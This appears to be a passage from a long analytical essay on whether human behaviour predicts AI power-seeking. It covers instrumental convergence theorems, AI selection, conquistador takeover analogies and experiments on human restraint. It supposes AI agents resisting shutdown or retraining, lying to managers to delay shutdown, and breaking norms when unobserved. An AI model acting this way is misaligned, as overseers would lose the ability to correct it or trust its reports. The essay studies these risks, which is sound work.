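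An agent with such a goal would let the manager switch it off. The chess program is a poor guide to whether developers can build one, because it can only move pieces and has no way to represent the plug. The software agent reads the company's email, so it can learn about the manager's plan for Thursday, and it has the means to interfere. If it lets the manager go ahead, that will be because its developers succeeded in limiting its goal.

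### What the reply gives up

People who say that an artificial agent could be dangerous without a drive to dominate cannot then use human attempts to dominate as evidence of that danger. This excludes much of the human record, including the driver who punches a man over a parking space and men who kill over an insult or to rise in a gang.

An indifferent agent also would not punish the manager for having planned the shutdown. If he cancelled the plan on Wednesday, the agent would have no further reason to threaten him. A human blackmailer might still enjoy the power he had gained, and a humiliated employee might want revenge even after getting her job back.

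The remaining kind is proactive aggression, as when the nephew poisons his uncle to get a house. Even then, only the nephew's choice of method helps predict what an artificial agent would do. He may want the house to impress his neighbours, and the agent need not share that motive.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a "gorilla problem", in which humans would be at the mercy of a more intelligent machine as gorillas are at the mercy of humans. *The Selfish Machine*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that natural selection shaped both gorillas and humans, so the comparison does not extend to a machine that it did not shape. The objection is fair if humans harm gorillas out of a desire for dominance. But people who clear a forest usually want timber or farmland, so a more limited version of the comparison still holds. It can show what happens to weaker creatures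 when a stronger one wants the land for something else.

### Do AI systems face selection of their own?

Pinker's last step assumes that natural selection does not shape AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disputes this. Selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and leaves more or fewer copies depending on those traits. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and the ones that sell well become more common.

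Hendrycks argues that competition among developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection, and that this favours selfish systems. A selfish system, in this sense, behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it feels anything. For example, a company whose agent keeps stopping to ask for permission may lose customers to a rival whose agent works without asking. If every company responds to that pressure, agents that ask for permission will become rarer without anyone intending it.

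An academic paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, argues instead that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals. One of its authors explains the comparison in the Human Progress essay. Developers decide which AI systems to copy and build on, much as a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. They choose systems that are friendly and obedient, and sometimes end up with systems that flatter their users. On this view, AI systems do undergo selection, but people control it, and it makes the systems tamer.

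Defenders of the domestication view admit that it depends on this control. An earlier Human Progress essay warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. The later one says that systems able to copy themselves should probably be banned, since they could go "feral" like escaped farm animals. After enough rounds of copying, the survivors would be those hardest to switch off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) illustrates how hard such survivors can be to eliminate by noting that, after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one of their infectious diseases, smallpox.

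The two sides largely agree about what uncontrolled selection would produce, but disagree about how much control developers have now. The comparison with domestication is also less comforting than it sounds, because breeders can select for aggression, as some have with guard dogs and fighting cocks. Companies want agents that finish the job as well as obey, so they may not select only for obedience.

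Suppose the company that employs the manager tests 100 versions of its agent and keeps the ten that finish the most projects. Five of the 100 have learned to delay a shutdown by falsely reporting that a file is still copying. The delay gives them more time to work, so all five make the top ten, and half of the next generation descends from agents that lie about shutdowns. The trait disappears if the company reads the agents' logs and discards all five. If it catches only the three clumsiest liars, the two more skillful ones pass the trait on to the next generation.

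None of these agents needs a desire to dominate anyone. Selection would spread any behavior that gets past the obstacle without putting off the people doing the selecting. That could be working faster or being polite, but it could also be deception if the company checks results more carefully than methods. Open aggression would be harder to breed by accident, because most companies would notice if an agent threatened a manager and would get rid of the agent.

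### Asking which mechanism is responsible

Both sides of the argument about selection reason from a behaviour's origins. In 2022, AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed asking instead how the behaviour works in humans and whether a machine would work the same way.

Turner and Pope used the example of building a machine that values diamonds, a problem researchers had approached by thinking about idealised mathematical agents. They pointed out that some humans already value diamonds, so there must be a true step-by-step account of how a mind comes to do so. They were mainly interested in how to give machines good values, but asking how a mind comes to have its values can also help to predict harmful behaviour.

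They think an explanation of why parents love their children would mostly concern what happens during a person's life. Genes cannot contain a description of someone's particular children. They build a brain with fairly crude reward signals, and most parents come to love their children as that brain learns from experience. Saying that evolution made parents love their children leaves out nearly all of this process.

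That criticism also applies to Pinker and to Zador and LeCun, who infer that a machine will lack a trait because it lacks the evolutionary history that produced the trait in humans. Something with a different history can still have a mechanism that does the same job. When a commenter argued that machines would lack empathy because they lack that evolutionary history, Turner replied that the same reasoning would show that planes cannot fly, because they didn't evolve under pressure to fly.

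Pinker's argument is stronger for dominance than for amassing resources. He traces dominance to brain circuits that respond to testosterone, which a machine lacks, but for amassing resources he gives only an evolutionary history. A person may save money because she enjoys being richer than her sister or because she has worked out that she will need it next year, and a machine that plans could save for the second reason.

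We can ask the same question about the employee. If she shoves her manager in a rage, the cause probably includes a rush of adrenaline, which the agent doesn't have. If she invents a client who wants her to stay, she may do it because similar lies have worked for her before. An agent could acquire that habit too, if its developers rewarded it for finished projects and some of its lies helped it finish them. Under Turner and Pope's test, we should therefore take her lie more seriously than her shove as evidence about the agent. Hesse's distinction between vertical and horizontal relations would lead to the same conclusion.

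The test is hard to carry out. One commenter said they had never seen a truly mechanistic and robust explanation of anything in human psychology. Turner sketched how people become kind, but he used letters in place of the actual reward circuits and childhood experiences, and admitted he could fill in only parts of the sketch. Another commenter compared the proposal to announcing that nuclear forces contain a lot of energy, which is true but of little use until someone knows how to extract it. Turner and Pope's supporters answered that few people had seriously tried. That may justify more research, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast now and has to guess at the mechanism.

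Another objection is that a shared mechanism may produce different behaviour in different circumstances. A commenter suggested that humans treat one another decently partly because they have roughly similar power, and doubted that someone who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood would turn out kind. Defenders of the proposal pointed to vegans and to parents, who are usually good to children much weaker than themselves. They also complained that the objection was itself an analogy and did not describe a mechanism. That is fair, but anyone applying the test still has to check the circumstances as well as the cause.

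A third commenter doubted that human values are as stable as they look, and suggested that they seem stable because humans cannot do very much. For example, people had wanted sex and had children, but once contraception let them have sex without having children, many did. Turner disagreed with this account of what people had originally wanted. Still, it gives a reason for caution about the agent. Even if the agent learned to lie the same way the employee did, it might use the habit differently once it had options that she never had.

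## What does instrumental convergence predict without any human evidence?

Turner and Pope's test requires knowing how a behaviour arises in humans, and usually nobody knows. Instrumental convergence offers a way to make some predictions without that knowledge. For example, an agent might try to stay switched on because doing so would help it achieve nearly any final goal. But it is unclear how many goals "nearly any" covers, and whether, for those goals, the reason to stay on is strong enough to determine what the agent does.

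### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five goals

The idea comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it at a 2008 conference and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that goal-seeking systems would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

According to the abstract of *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), goal-seeking systems would try to understand and improve their own workings. They would clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes they want more. Almost all of them would protect this function from changes and guard against tampering with whatever measures their success. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

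An agent that wants 100 finished projects, for instance, will stop too early if someone tampers with its counter, so it has a reason to guard the counter.

Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 but thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower can sometimes resist. He listed five instrumental goals that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, along with circumstances in which they would not help.

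| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists next year can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy can do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will work towards the present goal only if it still has that goal | Others will trade with it only if it visibly adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
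| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | It can get reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | It can make more of what it wants from the same materials | Developing or learning the technology costs more than it saves |
| Resources | Matter, energy and time can serve almost any project | Equally strong rivals already hold them |

Bostrom argues that an agent with a modest goal might not stop once it had enough. His example is an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, then check again, and so on. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop.

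### Useful goals and likely goals

Bostrom argues that because certain things would be useful to most agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

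The philosopher David Thorstad draws the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and adds that agents usually have several goals, so one goal can limit how far an agent pursues another. He also points out that the case for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

To move from "useful" to "likely", one has to compare the agent's options and ask how many possible goals favour each.

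### A counting example

Suppose we know nothing about the final goal of the software agent whose manager plans to switch it off on Thursday. Accepting the shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others: finishing the project, handing it to another team or deleting it. Researchers represent our ignorance of its goal with a random agent, whose utilities are drawn at random.

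1. Draw a utility for each of the four outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Any continuous distribution will do, such as one that makes every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Ties then have probability zero.
2. The agent prefers to stay on if at least one of the three other outcomes has a higher utility than shutdown.
3. All four utilities come from the same distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to have the highest one. Shutdown therefore comes out on top with probability 1/4.
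4. The agent prefers to stay on with probability 3/4.

If staying on leads to any of *n* outcomes, the same steps give a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 1/2 when there is one alternative to shutdown and 9/10 when there are nine.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If staying on instead led to one of the three outcomes at random, the agent would compare shutdown with the average of the three. With a symmetric distribution, such as the one between 0 and 1, it would prefer to stay on only half the time.

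The 3/4 also measures how often a random agent prefers to stay on, not how much it would give up to do so. Suppose all utilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and staying on lowers the agent's utility by 0.25, perhaps because it uses up resources the agent values. The probability that the agent still prefers to stay on falls to about 1/2. Gallow's point about billionaires therefore matters even in this simple case.

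### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require the utilities to be drawn independently from one distribution.

The same four outcomes illustrate their method. Any four different utilities, say 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give shutdown the highest utility, and the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18, which is again 3/4. Turner and colleagues likewise start with any beliefs about what the agent values, swap the values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each option.

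Their agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward in each. Thorstad describes one of their examples, in which the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Once in a room, the agent can move between several states but can never leave. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself.

In Thorstad's simplified version, the theorem rests on these assumptions:

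- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The reward depends only on the agent's current state, and a constant discount makes later rewards count for less.
- The agent always follows the best possible plan for its rewards.
- The larger option contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that by swapping the labels of some states, we can turn every future available under the smaller option into one available under the larger.
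- The agent can reach the states behind these two options only by choosing the options themselves.

Under these assumptions, at least as many ways of swapping the rewards favour the larger option as favour the smaller one, whatever the discount. By this count, the right-hand room in the example does at least as well as the left-hand room, and both do at least as well as shutdown. Unlike the counting example, the theorem does not give a probability such as 3/4.

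Turner and colleagues also define power as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by following the best plan from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because power should concern the future. E is the average over the possible rewards. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of swapping the rewards between states.

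### From staying on to seizing resources

An agent can avoid shutdown without harming anybody. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they offer very little argument for this.

He considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as much as it can, so that nobody can close them. But getting rid of humans could also close off options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agent seeks power by definition. But power in this sense is only a good position for achieving one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

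In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already derived resource acquisition directly, using a different model. They divide the world into regions and add up the agent's utility across them. The agent can extract resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose humans live in a region the agent doesn't care about. If extracting resources there yields at least as many resources as it uses, and the gains let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan includes extracting them.

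An agent that cares somewhat about what happens in the human region may still take resources from it. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the humans' resources and 15 with them. If events in the human region can change its utility by at most 3, it will still take resources there, because 15 is more than 10 + 3. If they can change its utility by as much as 6, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

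The derivation is valid, but the model assumes much of what critics dispute. In the model, more resources never harm the agent, and the agent can predict the results of its actions almost perfectly. The model can include people who fight back or offer a deal only if the agent can predict what they will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents must rely on approximations, and that their model cannot show when such agents would start to behave this way.

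### Counting sheep

Thorstad next objects to the counting. He asks us to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, it does something like count sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and staying out of it still leads to three outcomes. If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The same reasoning that gave a 3/4 chance of avoiding shutdown now gives a 3/4 chance that the agent chooses permanent harmlessness.

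Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could easily remove the danger by building a big enough Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state and would value all nine about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But it means that the number of states an option leads to does not show how attractive the option is, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

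The objection seems right about random agents. There is no natural way to divide an outcome into parts, so whoever sets up the model can raise or lower the 3/4 by dividing the outcomes differently. The objection is weaker when we know something about the goal. If the software agent wants a finished project, all nine dream states and shutdown are worthless to it, and it will avoid them if it can. Its reason to stay on then comes from the goal and doesn't depend on counting outcomes.

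### Possible goals and trained goals

Even a reliable count of possible goals would not show which goals an agent is likely to have. In the two-room example, Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2, two on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right would make it go right instead. Most such swaps produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the original agent still shuts itself down because it acts on the values it has.

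The count would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her would greatly increase the number of swaps that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

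The comparison shows that the count cannot replace an account of training, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out. But training need not make an agent more willing to accept shutdown. The company that kept the agents with the most finished projects, for instance, would have favoured some that lied to delay shutdown. Training could push the probability well below or well above 3/4, depending on what developers reward and what they notice.

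### The tendencies that Gallow finds

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what would follow. He assumes that we expect the agent to like every outcome equally, and that each outcome is as likely to exceed this expectation as to fall short of it by the same amount. He also assumes that learning how much the agent likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. He allows the agent to care about how it gets what it wants. For example, an agent that calculates the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the planet.

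Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts when it has no later choices to make. But Gallow finds three tendencies in other situations.

When there are at least three acts to choose from, the agent is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. For this result Gallow also assumes that the utilities follow the same bell curve. The expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities. High and low utilities partly cancel out in that average, so it varies only about 71 per cent as much as the utility of a guaranteed outcome, and the coin toss is less often the best option or the worst. This tendency might even favour shutdown, because what a novel and disruptive agent does if it survives may be harder to predict than what happens if it doesn't.

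The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose the manager plans to retrain the software agent instead of switching it off, and that after retraining it would certainly choose project A. If it avoids retraining, it can choose A or B. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so with utilities drawn as in the counting example, it prefers to avoid retraining with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he doesn't claim it holds in every situation.

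Finally, the agent tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers one prize a day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are five prizes and their utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. This is the counting example with *n* equal to 4.

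However, an agent that prefers more choices may still risk its own survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same two options again. All else equal, Gallow's random agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing opens up many possible plans, any of which it might happen to like.

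That follows from taking "we know nothing about its desires" literally, though it sounds absurd for an agent with an ordinary goal, since dying would usually prevent it from achieving the goal. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. He adds that "more likely than the alternatives" can still mean "unlikely". For example, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

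### Tarsney on power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. His random agents may have any utilities, as long as they are not indifferent among all outcomes and we have no reason to expect them to favour one outcome over another.

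Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it bring about every lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) that the second does, and some more. If the first option extends that range in every direction, as having more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

This gives some support to the claim about survival. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery, the one that results from its absence. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so surviving would not reduce its options.

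He and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because he makes this idealisation and Gallow doesn't. The idealisation fits the manager's case imperfectly, because a manager who finds on Friday that the agent is still running will not act as if it were off, even if it is idle.

Tarsney also accepts that real options are rarely this simple to compare, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He then proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could reliably match what random agents prefer.

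His proof uses a choice between removing one outcome and making one outcome more likely. Suppose one of four candidates will replace the manager. The agent can strike one candidate off the list, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. Or it can recommend one, who then has a probability of 1/2, while the other three have 1/6 each. These are the expected utilities for two kinds of agent:

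| Agent | Strike one off | Recommend one |
|---|---|---|
| Has a single fear (0 for one candidate, 1 for the others) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Has a single wish (1 for one candidate, 0 for the others) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that fears only one candidate can guarantee a good result by striking that candidate off. Even if it used a recommendation as well as it could, by supporting someone else, the feared candidate would still have a 1/6 chance of being chosen. An agent that wants only one candidate does better by recommending that candidate. So we can't say which option gives more power without information about agents' goals, specifically whether they tend to have one fear or one wish.

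Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a limited sense, which may not predict much unless an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. He also leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends order a pizza together and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each can get any pizza without taking power from the rest. But a manager determined to switch an agent off does not defer in this way, so the agent can stay on only if the manager fails or changes his mind.

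### The choice between methods

Suppose the software agent does have a strong reason to be running on Friday. It could ask for more time, finish early, lie, threaten the manager or use force. None of the theorems ranks these five methods.

One of Gallow's results shows that we can predict little about an agent's choice if we know nothing about its goals. In a single choice among *n* acts, a random agent picks any given act with probability at least 1/2^(*n* − 1). With five methods, this minimum is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, whether the method is asking politely or using force.

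We can also predict something about an agent's methods if we assume that it cares only about results and has no other reason to prefer cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that such an agent will trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more than it could get by force or other means.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to prefer plans that are more likely to work. As special cases, they expect it to prefer fast plans to slow ones, and plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. For the software agent, this would favour finishing the project before Thursday, because that does not depend on the manager's answer. A request leaves the decision with him. So does a threat, since he may refuse to give in, and so does a lie, though he would decide on false information. Force might prevent him from deciding, but only if it succeeded. The preference for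 plans that depend less on others' decisions holds only when all else is equal, so a request that nearly always works would still be preferable to a risky attempt to bypass him.

None of these proofs uses human cases, which are also weak evidence for instrumental convergence itself. People with very different aims gather wealth, but Bostrom notes that they do much of this to gain status, friends, mates and influence, which a machine may not care about.

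Human evidence is more useful for predicting the manager. Which method works best depends on how often managers grant extra time, how easily they detect lies and whether they give in to threats. The agent would have to estimate these things, and we can estimate them from the same kind of evidence. Because the manager is human, this works even if the agent doesn't resemble one. But we can predict that the agent will use the best method only if it also knows which method is best and has no other goal, such as honesty, that rules that method out.

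## Does human restraint count against the prediction?

Humans leave many useful things alone because taking them would hurt somebody or break a rule. Nearly everyone could use more money, for example, but very few people rob banks. A capable artificial agent that resembled humans in this respect might have good reason to want power and still not seize it.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad uses the example of bank robbery to distinguish three increasingly strong claims about instrumental convergence that people often confuse.

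1. Some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so the first claim holds for him. But he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

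The second claim doesn't establish the third, because an agent can pursue something without pursuing it by every available means. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money. Few people pursue it by robbing banks, and fewer try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. An agent might likewise ask for a larger computing budget and stop there.

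So far, human behaviour serves only as a counterexample to the idea that agents pursue whatever would be useful to them. A single agent that doesn't is enough to refute that idea, even if it is nothing like a machine. But we can't predict that a machine will hold back as people do without knowing what holds people back.

### Values or weakness

A woman may decide not to rob a bank because she cares about the people she would hurt, or because she expects to fail. A small calculation shows why her behaviour often looks the same in both cases.

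Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and doing nothing 0.6, the value of the tolerable life she would put at risk. If she has no scruples and her chance of success is *p*, trying is worth *p*, so she tries only when *p* is above 0.6. A second woman has the same prospects but subtracts 0.5 for the harm to others, whether or not the robbery succeeds. For her, trying is worth *p* − 0.5. Even certain success would be worth only 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so she never tries.

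| Chance of success | Value of trying without scruples | Value of trying with scruples | Who tries (doing nothing is worth 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000001 | −0.499999 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Only the woman without scruples |

Someone who starts out thinking the two types are equally likely should still think so after watching a thousand refusals at a probability of one in a million, because both types would have refused every time. A single refusal at a probability of 0.9 would distinguish them.

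An ordinary person's chance of taking over a country is much closer to one in a million than to 0.9, so the rarity of would-be dictators is almost no evidence that scruples hold people back. Thorstad avoids this problem by supposing that he could get away with the robbery, but then his evidence is his own prediction of what he would do.

Small thefts are more informative, since they often carry little risk. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, museums and other places in 40 countries for *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). The employees could easily have kept them. About 40 per cent tried to contact the owner when the wallet held no money, and about 51 per cent when it held roughly $13. Weakness can't explain why people were more honest when they had more to gain by keeping the wallet. At least for small sums, scruples seem to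 stop many people from stealing even when it is easy.

### How much scruples can bear

The second woman's scruples stop her from trying only because of the numbers above. If success were worth 2 instead of 1, she would try whenever her chance of success was above 0.55. If she counted the harm as 0.1 instead of 0.5, she would try whenever that chance was above 0.7.

These changes correspond to two ways Thorstad thinks an agent's goals would have to go wrong for it to become a catastrophic danger. It could give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it could value something else so much that this harm no longer mattered. A milder fault, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, would not make it dangerous.

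Thorstad accepts that training can produce odd goals. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. He doubts that such faults would become catastrophic in systems that know a great deal about human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But it gave up nothing by refusing and had no means of causing the tumours, so its answer resembles a refusal at odds of one in a million. The answer shows that the model can produce the right reasons, but a competent swindler can do that too.

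The value of doing nothing also matters. Most people who don't rob banks have a job, friends and a home to go back to. The software agent whose manager plans to switch it off on Thursday may have no such fallback. If it cares only about finishing the project, and nobody else will finish it, doing nothing is worth 0. Without scruples, it would try anything with some chance of working. Even with the second woman's scruples, it would try whenever its chance of success exceeded 0.5.

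Some people who refuse to rob a bank don't do this kind of calculation, because they don't treat the money as a reason at all, however much there is. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) compares the two attitudes using speed cameras and fraud. Drivers slow down before a camera and speed up after it, because the fine is a price that a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay. The ban on fraud, by contrast, is supposed to exclude the fraudster's gain as a reason to commit it.

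Baum and colleagues argue that training by reward can teach an agent a norm only as a penalty to weigh against other rewards. In their example, an email agent negotiating a stalled deal could close it by disclosing a confidential message. If training penalizes disclosures only when somebody notices them, an agent that never discloses never gets more reward than one that discloses when nobody will notice, and it gets less when an unnoticed disclosure is the only way to close the deal. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in an earlier paper, *Norms at a Price*, that no training data could distinguish the two agents.

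This is a good reason not to infer an agent's values from its record under supervision, but a weaker reason to expect it to have none. Children also learn norms partly through praise and punishment, and some grow into adults who return lost wallets. Baum and colleagues allow that training might produce something like a real prohibition in an agent, but they claim that reward does not select for one and that watching the agent's behaviour cannot confirm that one exists.

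### Three conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century that help show what humans do when great power comes within reach. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wanted to show that an AI might take over the world without enormous resources or godlike technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, fled the capital when its people rose against him, and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then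 killed him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles, his opponents had more cannons.

None of the three men showed much restraint once he saw an opening. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies in Mexico. In *Conquest*, Winter recounts that the priest Bartolomé de las Casas, who witnessed the invasion of the Americas, described massacres by Cortés and Pizarro.

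Historians object to the picture of a few Spaniards defeating an empire. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a "blatant falsehood". The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a place to retreat to. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reports that Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders often forged the alliances themselves. Restall also argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century.

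Historians agree less about why the Spaniards won. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) rejects the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods and credits mainly technology, including ships, steel and printing presses. The archaeologist R. Alan Covey, whose history of Peru Dyck reviews, plays down both technology and disease. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, argued that disease was the main cause, because smallpox had killed so many people and thrown both empires into disorder. Kokotajlo added a caveat about disease, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success.

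Kokotajlo accepts much of what historians say about allies. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, and in the discussion afterward he put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. The historians' corrections therefore don't undermine his main point, that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. But they do make the conquests a less clean test of restraint. The Tlaxcaltecs also chose war when their chances improved, and they had an old enemy to fear, so their choice doesn't show a lack of scruples.

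The conquerors' chances were also well below 0.9. Kokotajlo says that Cortés's men came close to being wiped out several times, and that perhaps six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Men who attempt a conquest at such odds either overrate their chances or have little to lose. Dyck notes that the historian Stefan Rinke sees Cortés as a typical minor nobleman hoping to make his way in the New World. If staying at home was worth only 0.1 to such a man, and he had no scruples, a chance of success slightly above 0.1 would have made the attempt worthwhile.

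Conquistadors were volunteers, and most Spaniards never joined an expedition. Las Casas went to the Caribbean and held a grant of forced indigenous labour there, but he later gave it up and spent decades campaigning against the conquerors' actions. The conquests show that some humans will seize power over millions when they can, but not how many would.

### Rulers with and without checks

King Leopold II had to govern Belgium with an elected parliament, but from 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, without such checks. His agents there took hostages, killed people and cut off hands to make villagers collect rubber. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007) that the difference in institutions explains the contrast between his two reigns better than racism does. Racism is hard to rule out, though,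 because the people he ruled differed along with the institutions. He may have had real scruples that applied to Belgians but not to the Congolese.

Dictators in general are less informative than Leopold, who inherited his throne. Most of them had to fight or scheme for power, and people unwilling to betray or kill a rival tend to drop out. Their cruelty therefore reflects both what absolute power does to people and what kind of person gets it.

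Some leaders have given up power voluntarily. In 1783, George Washington resigned his command of a victorious army whose unpaid officers were furious with Congress. He later left the presidency after two terms, although no law required him to. Nelson Mandela stepped down as president of South Africa in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed him a second. Both men had a real chance to keep power, so their restraint is better evidence of values than the restraint of an ordinary citizen who had no such chance.

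But it isn't clear which values. Washington cared a great deal about his reputation, and an agent might not care about its own. He also held people in slavery until his death, so he did not show the same restraint toward everyone in his power. The Roman dictator Sulla also gave up his office, after having many of his opponents killed.

### Experiments on power

Experiments can give power to people who did not seek it, which removes some of the selection bias. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, who can do nothing in return. Christoph Engel pooled results from 616 versions of the game in *Dictator Games* (2011). On average, players gave away about 28 per cent of the money, and about 36 per cent of players gave nothing. Every player could have kept all the money, so a lack of power can't explain the gifts.

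But generosity depends on what else players can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let players take money from the stranger as well as give it. Far fewer gave anything, and many took. Some players who look kind in the ordinary game may only be avoiding the meanest option available.

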